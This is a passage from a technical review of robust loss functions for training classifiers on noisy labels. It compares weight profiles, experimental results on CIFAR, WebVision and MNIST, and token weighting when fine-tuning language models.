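The best peak moves from 1/3 at 20% noise to 1/2 at 40% and 2/3 at 60% and 80%. Wang, Kodirov and colleagues conclude that training should emphasise easier examples as noise increases. This makes sense, because a low p is stronger evidence of a wrong label when more labels are wrong.

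The evidence for a steady trend is weaker than it looks in the table. If we compare the best epoch of each run instead of the last, the best peaks are 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. On CIFAR-100, a peak at 1/3 beat one at 1/2 at all three symmetric noise rates tested, from 20% to 60%. The table also comes from single runs, and some entries look like accidents. A peak at 2/3 scored 52.7% at one noise rate, but 85.5% at a lower rate and 72.5% at a higher one, so the network that scored 52.7% may have failed to learn several classes.

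One of the paper's results is an average over five trials. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, a peak at 1/3 gave 59.3% accuracy, compared with 51.5% for cross-entropy with the same weight decay. The standard deviations were at most 0.4 points, so the advantage over cross-entropy is secure, though the best position of the peak may still be uncertain.

The two-group snapshot explains only part of the results in the table. With the settings used at 40% noise, the forty mislabelled examples receive 83% of the weight for a peak at 1/3, 40% for a peak at 1/2 and 22% for a peak at 2/3. Equal weights also give them 40%, but final accuracy was only 44.9% with equal weights, compared with 83.3% for the peak at 1/2. The snapshot leaves out examples in the middle of the range, which the network is still learning. With the peak at 1/2, an example at p = 0.01 has 2% of the weight of one at p = 1/2. Under equal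 weights, an example has the same influence however low its p is.

The unhinged loss also weights all examples equally, but it succeeds where equal weights along the common direction fail because its gradient points in a different direction. With ten classes, a mislabelled cat photograph lowers the "cat" logit by 0.1 under the unhinged loss, but by nearly 1 along the common direction once the network is confident that it shows a cat. For the hundred cats with 40% symmetric noise, the net pull towards "cat" stays at 50 under the unhinged loss, but falls from 56 to 20 with equal weights along the common direction as the network becomes confident.

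### Shifting and stretching absolute error

Ou and Zhang take the low weight that absolute error gives examples at the start of training and correct it for the number of classes. They use each example's margin, log(p/(1 − p)), which averages about −5.1 in an untrained network on CIFAR-100. At that margin, absolute error gives an example only 2.4% of its peak weight.

Let m be an example's margin and M the size of the average initial margin. They propose two changes to any profile:

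- **Scaling** gives an example the weight that the original profile has at margin τm/M.
- **Shifting** gives it the weight that the original profile has at margin m + M − τ.

An untrained example has m = −M on average, so both formulas give it the weight at margin −τ. The starting weight therefore depends on τ and no longer on the number of classes. With τ = 2, the starting weight under absolute error is 42% of the peak.

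The table shows CIFAR-100 results in per cent, averaged over three runs. Ou and Zhang took the cross-entropy figures from an earlier paper.

| Loss | Clean | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.33 | 39.92 | 7.59 | 40.17 | – |
| Absolute error | 3.69 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 2.53 | 2.09 |
| Absolute error, shifted | 68.57 | 49.95 | 13.10 | 39.83 | 47.91 |
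| Absolute error, scaled | 70.97 | 60.57 | 24.44 | 44.48 | 54.70 |

Absolute error fails on this dataset, but scaling it nearly matches cross-entropy on clean labels and beats it by 20 points at 40% symmetric noise. Scaling also raised the clean accuracy of an asymmetric loss from 49.3% to 70.6%, so the benefit is not specific to absolute error. The figures for shifting are less certain because a second table in the same paper lists 44.60% instead of 49.95% at 40% symmetric noise, and 8.08% instead of 13.10% at 80%.

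Ou and Zhang attribute the advantage of scaling to how slowly its weights fall as the margin grows. The shifted profile falls much faster, so correctly labelled examples lose their weight before the network has learned them well. Scaling stretches the profile around p = 1/2 and leaves the peak there. Shifting moves the whole profile towards harder examples, which puts the peak at about p = 0.11 for the τ used at 40% noise.

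In the two-group snapshot, the mislabelled examples receive 40% of the weight under the scaled profile, the same as under ordinary absolute error. Under the shifted profile they receive 96%, slightly more than under cross-entropy. Both profiles give untrained examples a useful weight, but only the scaled one keeps the part that protects against wrong labels.

Even scaling weakens the protection against wrong labels somewhat. If the wrong labels in the snapshot were at p = 0.01, they would receive 26% of the weight after scaling, compared with 12% before. The best τ accordingly rose with the noise. Between clean labels and 60% symmetric noise, it rose from 2.0 to 3.0 for the scaled profile and from 2.0 to 4.0 for the shifted one. A larger τ lowers the starting weight, so at high noise it was worth learning more slowly to memorise less.

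Ou and Zhang also tested both changes on their subsets of WebVision. These are single runs, with accuracies in per cent.

| Classes | Cross-entropy | Absolute error | Shifted | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.40 | 3.68 | 60.76 | 66.72 |
| 200 | 70.26 | 0.50 | 59.31 | 71.92 |
| 400 | 70.16 | 0.25 | 47.32 | 71.87 |

The scaled version did slightly better than cross-entropy in all three cases. The shifted version fell further behind as the number of classes increased. This fits the calculation above, since more classes require a larger shift, which moves the peak to even harder examples.

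### Adding a constant to the labelled logit

The constant that Staats and colleagues add to the labelled logit during training, in a paper at the AAAI conference in 2025, is a simpler repair. With a constant ε, the probability p becomes

p' = e^ε p / (e^ε p + 1 − p),

and absolute error becomes 1 − p', with W(p) = p'(1 − p'). Adding ε to the labelled logit adds ε to the margin, so this is the same operation as Ou and Zhang's shift.

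The two groups differ in how they choose the size of the shift. Staats and colleagues assume that the logits of an untrained network follow a standard normal distribution, and search for the ε that makes the average p' equal to 0.15. This gives an ε of about 0.5 for ten classes, 3.0 for a hundred and 5.2 for a thousand. Ou and Zhang's best shift for clean CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, was 3.1, close to the 3.0 from this method.

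With the constant of 3 that worked so well on clean CIFAR-100, absolute error reached only 44.2% accuracy at 40% noise, below cross-entropy's 46.5%. Halving the constant to 1.5 lowered clean accuracy from 76.5% to 74.8% but raised accuracy at 40% noise to 55.7%. Generalised cross-entropy still did better at that noise level, with 61.2%. These figures are averages over five seeds.

The weights explain this trade-off well. At p = 0.01, the weight under absolute error is 56% of its peak with ε = 3 and 17% with ε = 1.5. The mislabelled examples in the snapshot receive 98% of the total weight with ε = 3 and 90% with ε = 1.5, compared with 93% under cross-entropy. The order of these shares matches the order of the accuracies at 40% noise.

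The variation ratio, e^(2ε), leads to a similar conclusion. It is about 403 for ε = 3 and 20 for ε = 1.5. With a hundred classes and 40% symmetric noise, the correct label is about 149 times as common as each wrong one. This exceeds the variation ratio only for ε = 1.5, so the expected loss is certain to favour the correct label at that value but not at ε = 3.

On CIFAR-10, the required shift is small and only slightly reduces protection against wrong labels. With ε = 0.5, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.3% with clean labels and from 74.1% to 87.3% with 40% label noise, slightly above the 86.8% for generalised cross-entropy at that noise level.

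### A thousand classes and more

If low starting weights cause underfitting, we should be able to calculate how to prevent it before training. Staats and colleagues tested this on the full 1,000 classes of WebVision. Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 works on CIFAR-100, but it reached only 13.3% accuracy on WebVision. They found that q = 0.48 gives an untrained network with 1,000 classes the same average gradient at the labelled logit as q = 0.7 gives one with 100 classes.

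The weight profile gives nearly the same result. At p = 1/K, the weight is about 0.039 with a hundred classes and q = 0.7. With a thousand classes, it falls to 0.008 at the same q but is 0.036 at q = 0.48. Changing only q raised accuracy from 13.3% to 64.9%, above cross-entropy's 62.6%. The failed run used one seed and the successful runs used five, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of about 50 points. This is the best evidence for the starting-weight explanation, because the researchers used it to calculate the new q rather than searching for a value that worked.

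Absolute error with ε = 5.2 also learned WebVision, reaching 58.7% accuracy. Staats and colleagues found that the network was not confident enough when they removed ε for testing, because it had not learned to raise the labelled logit far without it. They therefore lowered ε in steps from 5.2 to 2.3, repeating this cycle three times during training. Accuracy rose to 62.7%, so changing the weighting during training helped here, as it did with optimised clipping.

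Shitara and Ochiai (2026), in *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise*, tested generalised cross-entropy with even more classes, training three kinds of network to recognise 2,731 American signs from video. They found that with a large q the initial gradient vanishes and the loss does worse than cross-entropy. With this many classes, q would have to be about 0.41 to give the same starting weight as q = 0.7 does with a hundred. At 20% symmetric noise, they selected q = 0.4 on validation data for one network and it also worked for a second, but the third needed q = 0.1. With less noise, they used q = 0.1 for all three. Matching the starting weight therefore seems to give more of an upper limit on q than a best value.

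Symmetric cross-entropy needed no such adjustment, and one setting worked for all three networks at every noise rate. The minimum weight it gives an example does not depend on the number of classes.

Shitara and Ochiai also measured variation between runs. At 20% noise, the standard deviation over three runs of one network was 4.3 points for generalised cross-entropy and 0.4 for cross-entropy, so robust losses may need more repeated runs than cross-entropy. Gaps of a few points in the single-seed results of both Wang groups could therefore be chance, but the gap between 8% and 67% on clean CIFAR-100 is too large for that.

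### Robust without being bounded or symmetric

The exponential profile corresponds to a loss with slope

f'(p) = −exp(T p(1 − p)) / (2p(1 − p)).

This loss rises without limit as p approaches 0 and falls without limit as p approaches 1. Wang, Hua and colleagues define its value as an integral from p to 1, which is infinite for every p. Changing the upper limit to 1/2 makes the integral finite for p between 0 and 1 and leaves the gradient unchanged. The loss is not symmetric, so the symmetric-loss theorem does not cover it.

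Wang, Hua and colleagues conclude that theorems about loss values are insufficient for judging robustness. Their results show that a loss can resist wrong labels without being bounded or symmetric. This doesn't contradict the symmetric-loss theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for robustness and doesn't cover losses that fail to meet it.

The shifted losses show that a bounded loss can do worse than an unbounded one. Absolute error with a constant ε added to the labelled logit always lies between 0 and 1, but with ε = 3 it did worse than cross-entropy, which is unbounded, on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise. A bound limits how much one example can add to the average loss, but the loss can still be steepest for the mislabelled examples.

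The cat photographs show why the exponential profile can work without either property. With T = 8 and 40% symmetric noise, the sixty correctly labelled photographs outweigh the forty mislabelled ones on the "cat" logit at every probability. Even as the network becomes certain, each photograph pulls by about 0.5, which leaves a net pull of 10 towards "cat". This depends on most labels being correct. At 60% noise, the pulls cancel when "cat" reaches a probability of about 0.95, whereas under absolute error they never cancel. The exponential profile keeps only part of the theoretical guarantee but speeds up learning.

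It is possible to raise the starting weight and keep exact symmetry, but only by using more than the labelled probability. Lemire Paquin and colleagues combine absolute error with the unhinged loss in a loss they call α-MAE:

(1 − α) × unhinged loss + αK(1 − p).

The gradient at the labelled logit has size (1 − α)(1 − 1/K) + αKp(1 − p). At p = 1/K, where an untrained example starts, this equals 1 − 1/K for any α, the same as under cross-entropy. With a hundred classes and α = 0.1, that starting gradient is 29% of the peak, compared with 4% under absolute error alone. For α between 0 and 1, the loss has no lower bound, like the unhinged loss, but it satisfies the symmetry condition exactly.

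## Tests of the explanation: weight ratios, training length and learning rate

A weight profile gives an example's weight at each value of p, but not the values of p that examples reach during training. The two-group snapshot assumes those values. Ou and Zhang measured the weights during training, and also varied the training length and learning rate while keeping the loss function the same.

### The ratio of clean to noisy weight

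They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with six losses and recorded each example's weight at each step, multiplied by the learning rate. Their ratio is the average weight of a correctly labelled example over all of training, divided by that of a mislabelled one.

*Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) proposes two of the losses as a way to avoid the underfitting of symmetric losses. With Ou and Zhang's settings, the weight is p(1 − p)(2 − p) for the asymmetric unhinged loss and p(1 − p)(3 + p)³ for asymmetric generalised cross-entropy. Ou and Zhang chose all the settings to cover many profile shapes rather than to get the best accuracy.

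Each pair of figures in the table gives the drop in test accuracy compared with clean labels, in percentage points, followed by the measured ratio. The snapshot ratio is W(0.95)/W(0.05), calculated from the formula of each loss.

| Loss | Snapshot ratio | 20% symmetric | 40% symmetric | 60% symmetric | Asymmetric | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 15.5 / 0.39 | 32.0 / 0.57 | 50.9 / 0.77 | 7.1 / 0.32 | 28.5 / 0.53 |
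| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.4 | 0.17 | 6.8 / 0.96 | 23.2 / 0.89 | 45.3 / 1.04 | 7.4 / 0.36 | 21.9 / 0.72 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 0.51 | 3.8 / 0.99 | 10.5 / 1.27 | 27.3 / 1.51 | 5.4 / 0.51 | 15.8 / 0.86 |
| Asymmetric unhinged loss | 0.54 | 2.1 / 3.10 | 5.9 / 2.96 | 13.9 / 2.83 | 2.5 / 0.81 | 12.1 / 1.11 |
| Absolute error | 1.00 | 1.9 / 3.56 | 4.4 / 3.33 | 11.5 / 3.22 | 2.2 / 1.00 | 10.4 / 1.32 |
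| Asymmetric generalised cross-entropy | 2.17 | 1.6 / 3.02 | 19.9 / 2.16 | 41.1 / 1.83 | 9.4 / 0.92 | 21.7 / 1.28 |

Cross-entropy's accuracies under symmetric noise are within one percentage point of those Hu and Ma found at the same three rates. The asymmetric noise was milder than in most of the earlier comparisons. Its rate was probably about 20%, since cross-entropy still reached 83.6%, compared with 74% to 75% in other groups' tests at 40% noise.

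For the first five losses, a higher ratio goes with a smaller drop in every column, apart from a near tie between cross-entropy and generalised cross-entropy under asymmetric noise. This is good evidence for the weighting explanation, but the ratio is partly a result of memorisation as well as a cause, because a memorised example has a high p and therefore little weight, which changes the average. The snapshot ratio avoids this problem because it is calculated without a training run, and it puts the same five losses in the right order under symmetric noise and human errors.

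The ratio does not explain the differences between noise rates. Under cross-entropy it doubles between 20% and 60% noise, while the drop in accuracy more than triples. The ratio rises because the network is less sure of the correct labels when there is more noise. In the cat example, when the pulls on "cat" cancel, a correctly labelled photograph has a weight of η and a mislabelled one has a weight of 1 − η/9. Their ratio is 0.20 at 20% noise, 0.42 at 40% and 0.64 at 60%.

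The total weight on wrong labels gives a better comparison across noise rates. If r is the measured ratio, the mislabelled examples receive this share of all the weight in training:

η / (η + (1 − η)r).

For cross-entropy, the share is 39% at 20% symmetric noise, 54% at 40% and 66% at 60%. For absolute error, it is 7%, 17% and 32% at the same noise levels. Loss functions with similar shares also lose similar amounts of accuracy. Symmetric cross-entropy at 40% noise has a share of 34% and loses 10.5 points, while absolute error at 60% noise has a share of 32% and loses 11.5 points.

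### A high ratio with a large drop

Asymmetric generalised cross-entropy is an exception to the pattern. At 40% symmetric noise it has a higher ratio than symmetric cross-entropy, but loses almost twice as much accuracy. In theory it should be very robust, because with these settings its expected loss is always lowest when the network gives the most common label a probability of 1, however small that label's lead.

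Underfitting probably explains the drop. The profile peaks at p = 0.6, but a CIFAR-10 example typically has a p of 0.06 before training, which gives it only 15% of the peak weight, compared with 23% under absolute error. Even with clean labels, accuracy was only 82.6%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five losses.

The accuracies also look like those of a network that has failed to learn whole classes. On CIFAR-10, a network with 90% accuracy would fall to about 81% if it missed one class, 72% if it missed two and 63% if it missed three. Accuracy with this loss was 81.1% at 20% symmetric noise, 73.2% under asymmetric noise and 62.7% at 40% symmetric noise. Ou and Zhang do not report accuracy by class, so the missed classes are only a guess. Their table already gives the best of five runs, to limit the effect of unlucky starting points.

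The ratio is therefore of little use for predicting accuracy when a network has not learned the clean examples. Test accuracy can drop because the network memorised wrong labels or because it learned less from the clean examples, and the weights on wrong labels can explain only the first kind of drop.

### How a bell-shaped profile widens an early lead

The measured ratios of the robust losses are much higher than their snapshot ratios. At 40% noise, absolute error has a measured ratio of 3.33, compared with 1.00 in the snapshot. Wrong labels have p = 0.05 in the snapshot, but p falls further in a network that resists memorising them.

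Ou and Zhang plotted the distribution of margins during training with 40% symmetric noise. Under the robust losses, the margins of clean and mislabelled examples spread out and separated, and the mislabelled examples' margins kept falling. Under cross-entropy, the two distributions stayed closer together and the mislabelled examples' margins kept rising.

This difference follows from the slope of the profile at low p. Clean examples get an early lead because their gradients point in similar directions. Suppose training has raised a clean example to p = 0.2, while similar photographs with correct labels have lowered a mislabelled one to p = 0.03. Under absolute error, the clean example has 5.5 times the weight of the mislabelled one, so the model learns it faster from then on. Under cross-entropy, the clean example has slightly less weight, 0.80 against 0.97.

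The same slope lets a network unlearn a wrong label. As p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the example's weight under absolute error drops to about a ninth of its earlier value, so the example has less and less effect in keeping the network fitted to the wrong label. Under cross-entropy the weight rises from 0.90 to 0.99, so the push back towards that label gets stronger as p falls.

Unlearning also explains why accuracy fell about half as much with the asymmetric unhinged loss as with symmetric cross-entropy at all three rates of symmetric noise, even though their snapshot ratios were nearly the same (0.54 and 0.51). If wrong labels are at p = 0.01 instead of 0.05, the ratio rises to 2.5 for the asymmetric unhinged loss but only to 0.81 for symmetric cross-entropy, whose weight never falls to zero.

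### Absolute error memorises if training is long enough

Once p passes the peak of a bell-shaped profile, clean examples lose weight as the network becomes more confident, just as they do under cross-entropy. Ou and Zhang predicted that wrong labels would eventually dominate under absolute error too. They tested this on MNIST with a constant learning rate and more epochs than usual, and the network eventually memorised the wrong labels.

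If the sixty clean examples in the snapshot reach p = 0.999 while the forty mislabelled examples stay at p = 0.05, each clean example has a weight of about 0.001 under absolute error. The clean examples then have a total weight of 0.06 and the mislabelled ones 1.9, so the mislabelled share rises from 40% to 97%. To bring it back to 40%, the network would have to push the wrong labels down to p = 0.001, which has the same weight as p = 0.999 because the weight profile is symmetric around p = 1/2.

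Memorisation takes longer the further the network has unlearned the wrong labels, but the delay is always finite. If the clean examples no longer have any effect, the simplified calculation used earlier for untrained examples gives 25 units of time for p to rise from 0.05 to 1/2, but about 1,013 if p starts at 0.001.

Most experiments end before this happens. Ou and Zhang's usual schedule for MNIST lasts 50 epochs and gradually lowers the learning rate, so the network takes only small steps by the time the wrong labels dominate. Some of the robustness that earlier papers credit to absolute error therefore comes from the training schedule.

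### Cross-entropy can resist noise at other learning rates

Conversely, a network trained with cross-entropy can become robust when only the learning rate changes. Ou and Zhang found this in another MNIST experiment with symmetric noise, where both raising and lowering the constant learning rate could have this effect.

A lower learning rate has much the same effect as early stopping. With steps ten times smaller, the network moves roughly a tenth as far in the same number of epochs, so it never becomes confident enough on the clean examples for them to lose most of their weight. The weight profile can explain this result, but it also implies that the protection against memorising wrong labels would disappear with enough extra epochs.

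The profile does not explain why a higher learning rate helps. Ou and Zhang attribute it to the implicit regularisation of stochastic gradient descent, a tendency of large, noisy steps to favour some solutions over others. Fitting a single wrong label may require a small, precise change to the parameters, which large steps keep undoing, but their experiment does not test this.

A loss is therefore robust to wrong labels only for a given training length and learning rate. Papers that compare losses usually use the same training schedule for all of them. This keeps the training conditions equal, but the schedule may end just before a model trained with one loss memorises the wrong labels and well after a model trained with another has done so.

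### Early-learning regularisation

Some methods prevent memorisation without relying on a fixed profile. Early-learning regularisation, which Liu, Razavian and colleagues developed from their theorem on early learning, compares each prediction with the network's own earlier predictions. For every training example it stores a target t, a set of class probabilities that it updates as a running average:

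new t = βt + (1 − β) × current prediction, with β between 0 and 1.

Let A = p_1 t_1 + ... + p_K t_K, which is large when the prediction and the target confidently agree. The method adds λ log(1 − A) to the cross-entropy of the example. Since this term falls as A rises, it rewards the network for sticking to what it predicted before. The gradient at logit j becomes

p_j − 1[j = label] + λ p_j (t_j − A)/(A − 1).

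For example, suppose that λ = 3, there are ten classes, and the target equals the current prediction. A cat mislabelled "horse" might have a predicted probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.05 for "horse", with the rest spread evenly over the other classes. Cross-entropy alone would raise the "horse" logit by 0.95 and lower the "cat" logit by 0.90. With the extra term, the "horse" logit rises by 0.34 and the "cat" logit rises by 0.36.

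For a correctly labelled cat example at p = 0.95, the pull towards "cat" grows from 0.05 to 1.43, and it approaches 1.5 instead of zero as p approaches 1. In the snapshot, the mislabelled examples' share of the pull on the labelled logits falls from 93% to 14%.

Without the logarithm, the extra pull on the correctly labelled cat would be about 0.13 instead of 1.38, and would shrink to zero as p approached 1. Liu, Razavian and colleagues also tried penalising the divergence between prediction and target, and found that the network overfitted the targets.

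Because the method uses the whole prediction, it can treat two examples with the same p differently. A photograph of a horse in fog, with 0.05 on "horse", 0.3 on "deer" and the rest spread evenly, keeps a pull of 0.93 towards its label, while the mislabelled cat keeps only 0.34. Like LiLAW, though, the method does not help with a rare horse that the network confidently classifies as a deer.

The next table gives test accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-34. Liu, Razavian and colleagues took the figures for cross-entropy and generalised cross-entropy from Zhang and Sabuncu's paper.

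| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 81.9 | 87.1 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 53.8 | 64.1 | 73.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 80.1 | 76.7 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 48.2 | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 18.1 | 29.2 | 29.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 42.7 | 47.2 | 73.3 |

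The largest gains are under asymmetric noise, where changing the profile helps least. Suppose the network cannot tell a hundred cat photographs apart, and forty of them carry the label "dog". If it gives "cat" a probability q and "dog" the rest, the average pull towards "cat" is

0.6 − q + λ(q − 1/2).

Under cross-entropy, λ is zero and the pull stops at q = 0.6. With λ = 3, the pull is 2q − 0.9, which is positive at q = 0.5 and grows as q rises, so the network becomes certain of "cat". The added term strengthens whichever class is ahead. This is also a risk, because if q fell below 0.45, it would drive the network towards "dog".

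Part of the 30-point gain on CIFAR-100 may come from the experimental setup. In the same paper, a reimplementation of symmetric cross-entropy reached 69.3% under 40% asymmetric noise, while Hu and Ma found 41.6%. However, *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* reports 68.1% from a separate run of early-learning regularisation, so early-learning regularisation does seem to work well there. On Clothing1M, which has real labelling errors, the gain over cross-entropy was smaller, from 69.1% to 72.9%.

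### Changing the profile during training

Dynamics-Aware Loss changes the weight profile during training. It starts from generalised cross-entropy, with W(p) = p^q (1 − p), and raises q linearly from a low starting value to 1.5. On CIFAR-100, q started at 0.6, so the peak of W moves from p = 0.375 to p = 0.6. The weight of an example at p = 0.01 falls from 0.06 at the start of training to 0.001 at the end. In the snapshot, the mislabelled examples' share falls from 68% to 13%.

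Ordinary generalised cross-entropy stops at q = 1. Above that, the loss is steepest for examples the network already gets right, and the expected loss is lowest when the network gives the most common label a probability of 1. Long training is still a problem with these values of q. If the clean examples reach p = 0.999 while the wrong labels stay at 0.05, the wrong labels receive 88% of the weight at q = 1.5.

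Once q passes 1, the method adds a bootstrapping term, −log of the largest predicted probability, and gradually increases its strength. This term raises the probability of the class the model already predicts, regardless of the label, which counteracts underfitting. The table shows test accuracy (%) for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Generalised, fixed q | Generalised, rising q | Rising q and bootstrapping |
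|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 67.9 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 25.8 | 61.9 | 66.2 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 75.0 | 58.8 | 72.2 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% instance-dependent | 61.4 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 43.8 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 64.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 8.5 | 22.2 | 30.9 | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 43.7 | 41.2 | 44.9 | 45.4 |
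| CIFAR-100, 40% instance-dependent | 45.3 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 60.4 |

The difference between the middle two columns of results is the benefit of changing the profile over time. It is small at 40% symmetric noise but reaches nine points on CIFAR-100 at 80%. Under 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the full method still does slightly worse than cross-entropy.

Raising q during training also makes the loss easier to tune. On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, changing a fixed q between 0.85 and 0.95 shifted accuracy by eight points, while changing the starting value of a rising q between 0.75 and 0.85 shifted it by about one point.

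On CIFAR-100, combining this loss with early-learning regularisation raised accuracy from 28.6% to 34.2% at 80% symmetric noise, but lowered it from 68.1% to 67.2% at 40% asymmetric noise. The two methods seem to help in partly different ways.

### Constraining the direction of the update

Mai (2026), in *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics*, left the loss alone and changed the update itself. The method, OrthoGrad, takes the gradient g for each array of weights w in the network and removes the part that is parallel to w:

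g − (g·w / ‖w‖²) w.

It then rescales the result to the original length of g and passes it to Adam. To a first approximation, such a step rotates the weights without changing their length.

In the main experiment, Mai trained small networks on 500 MNIST images with 30% of the labels wrong. Over five seeds, OrthoGrad raised the average test accuracy of a convolutional network from 52.2% to 69.0% and of a fully connected network from 64.0% to 67.7%. The convolutional network's accuracy on its noisy training labels fell from 96.8% to 71.2%, and the network fitted fewer of the wrong labels.

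A plausible reason is that longer weights tend to produce larger logits, which a network needs to fit its last few labels with confidence. The ordinary gradient had a clear component that lengthened the weights with 500 images, but with 48,000 it was already almost perpendicular to the weights, so OrthoGrad had little to remove.

The method did not prevent memorisation in a ResNet-18 trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% noise. Mai did not compare it systematically with weight decay or early stopping, so a simpler method might have done as well on MNIST. Still, the MNIST result and the experiments with sharpness-aware minimisation both show that a network can memorise less without any change to W(p).

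### When a network fits wrong labels first

In all the cases so far, networks learn correct labels before wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order in an arithmetic task. They used cross-entropy to train two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, gave some of those training pairs random wrong answers, and used the whole training set for every update.

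At the start of training, accuracy rose earlier on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. This happened with several optimisers and network sizes, and the gap was larger when there were fewer wrong labels. The weight profile cannot be the cause, because all examples start near p = 1/113, where cross-entropy gives them a weight of about 0.99.

Liu and Lu explain the result with gradients. Write G_c and G_n for the summed gradients of the clean and noisy subsets, and N_c and N_n for the number of examples in each. For a small step, the loss per example falls at a rate proportional to

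- G_c·(G_c + G_n) / N_c for the clean subset;
- G_n·(G_c + G_n) / N_n for the noisy subset.

They found that both rates were positive at first, although G_c and G_n partly opposed each other. They argue that the noisy rate can be higher because the noisy subset is smaller. Size alone cannot produce this, because the conflict between the gradients is divided among fewer noisy examples and so lowers the noisy rate more than the clean rate. The noisy gradients must also reinforce each other more strongly, per example, than the clean ones do.

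The structure of addition may explain why they do. For a fixed first number, every correct answer occurs exactly once, so the first number alone doesn't help to predict the answer. A random wrong answer breaks this pattern, because it may repeat the correct answer to another pair with the same first number. Among the training pairs that share a number with a mislabelled pair, on average about one also has the same label. For a correctly labelled pair, the average is only about η, the noise rate. A network can therefore lower its loss early on by linking single numbers to answers, which helps it fit the wrong labels more than the correct ones. This would also explain why the gap shrinks as the noise rate rises.

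Photographs are different because pictures of similar cats usually share the label "cat". The usual order of learning therefore seems to depend on similar inputs having the same correct label, not on a general tendency of networks to learn correct labels first.

Liu and Lu also report the effect on MNIST, but that evidence is weak because the networks had memorised almost nothing after one or two epochs. With 5% of the labels wrong, accuracy after the first epoch, which is a single update, was 10.9% on the wrong labels and 2.9% on the correct ones. A network that predicts the true class 2.9% of the time, with errors unrelated to the wrong labels, will match those labels by chance in (1 − 0.029)/9 of cases, or 10.8%. After the second epoch, accuracy on the correct labels was 46.3%, and the same formula gives 6.0% for the wrong ones, close to the measured 6.5%.

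Liu and Lu expect the reversal to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each batch contains different wrong labels and a step that helps fit some of them rarely helps fit others. Most of the image experiments described above used small batches.

Memorising wrong labels can hide what a network has learned from the correct ones without destroying it. The arithmetic networks eventually fitted all their labels, including the wrong ones. A network that has learned modular addition represents numbers as waves of various frequencies, and Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit. Even with 80% wrong labels, the filtered networks reached nearly perfect test accuracy, although the unfiltered ones did poorly.

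## Fine-tuning language models: when low-probability tokens should count less

A language model is also a classifier. It takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Supervised fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a task by training it on demonstrations, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Each token of a demonstration is the label of one training example, and the text before it is the input. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which gives each token a weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token.

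A token may have a low p because it is wrong, like a slip in arithmetic. It may also be arbitrary, like "essentially" where "basically" would have done as well, or correct but new to the model, like the name of an unfamiliar drug. A loss of the form f(p) gives all three the same weight if they have the same p, just as it gives the same weight to a rare horse and a mislabelled cat with the same p.

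A pretrained language model may already give most of the correct tokens a high probability, unlike the untrained networks in the image experiments. If it does, absolute error weights the tokens usefully from the first step.

### Generalised cross-entropy for tokens

Li and colleagues compared losses of the form

f(p) = (1 − p^a)/a,

which is generalised cross-entropy under another name, with a in place of q. They tried exponents up to 10, where the weight peaks at p = 0.91. The loss is convex for a below 1, with its peak below p = 1/2, and concave for a above 1, with its peak above p = 1/2. They call a loss "prior-leaning" if it favours tokens the model already finds likely, and "prior-averse" if it favours unlikely ones.

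They also tested cross-entropy restricted to tokens with p of at least 0.2, which is Piecewise-zero Loss with a cutoff of 0.2.

Suppose a demonstration has 85 tokens at p = 0.95 and 15 at p = 0.05, for a mean probability of about 0.8. The 15 unlikely tokens receive 77% of the weight under cross-entropy, 15% under absolute error and none under the restricted loss.

### From mathematics to unfamiliar puzzles

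For mathematics, Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models for one epoch on 67,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. They tested each model on five sets of problems, sampling 16 answers per problem. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, p ≥ 0.2 only | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
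| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

The restricted loss does about as well as absolute error, although it keeps the full cross-entropy weight on every token with a probability above 0.2. Most of the gain therefore comes from reducing the weight of tokens below that cutoff.

The two losses gave similar results on medical reasoning. With 23,000 training examples, their average scores over ten tests differed by at most 1.7 points, and absolute error had the higher average for one of the four models.

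The result reversed on figfont puzzles, which ask the model to read words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. After training on 40,000 puzzles with absolute error, none of the four models solved any new ones. With cross-entropy, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.20% and the other three solved at most 1.34%. Training with absolute error also lowered the string similarity score of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from 45 to 10, on a scale from 0 to 100, while training with cross-entropy raised it to 82.

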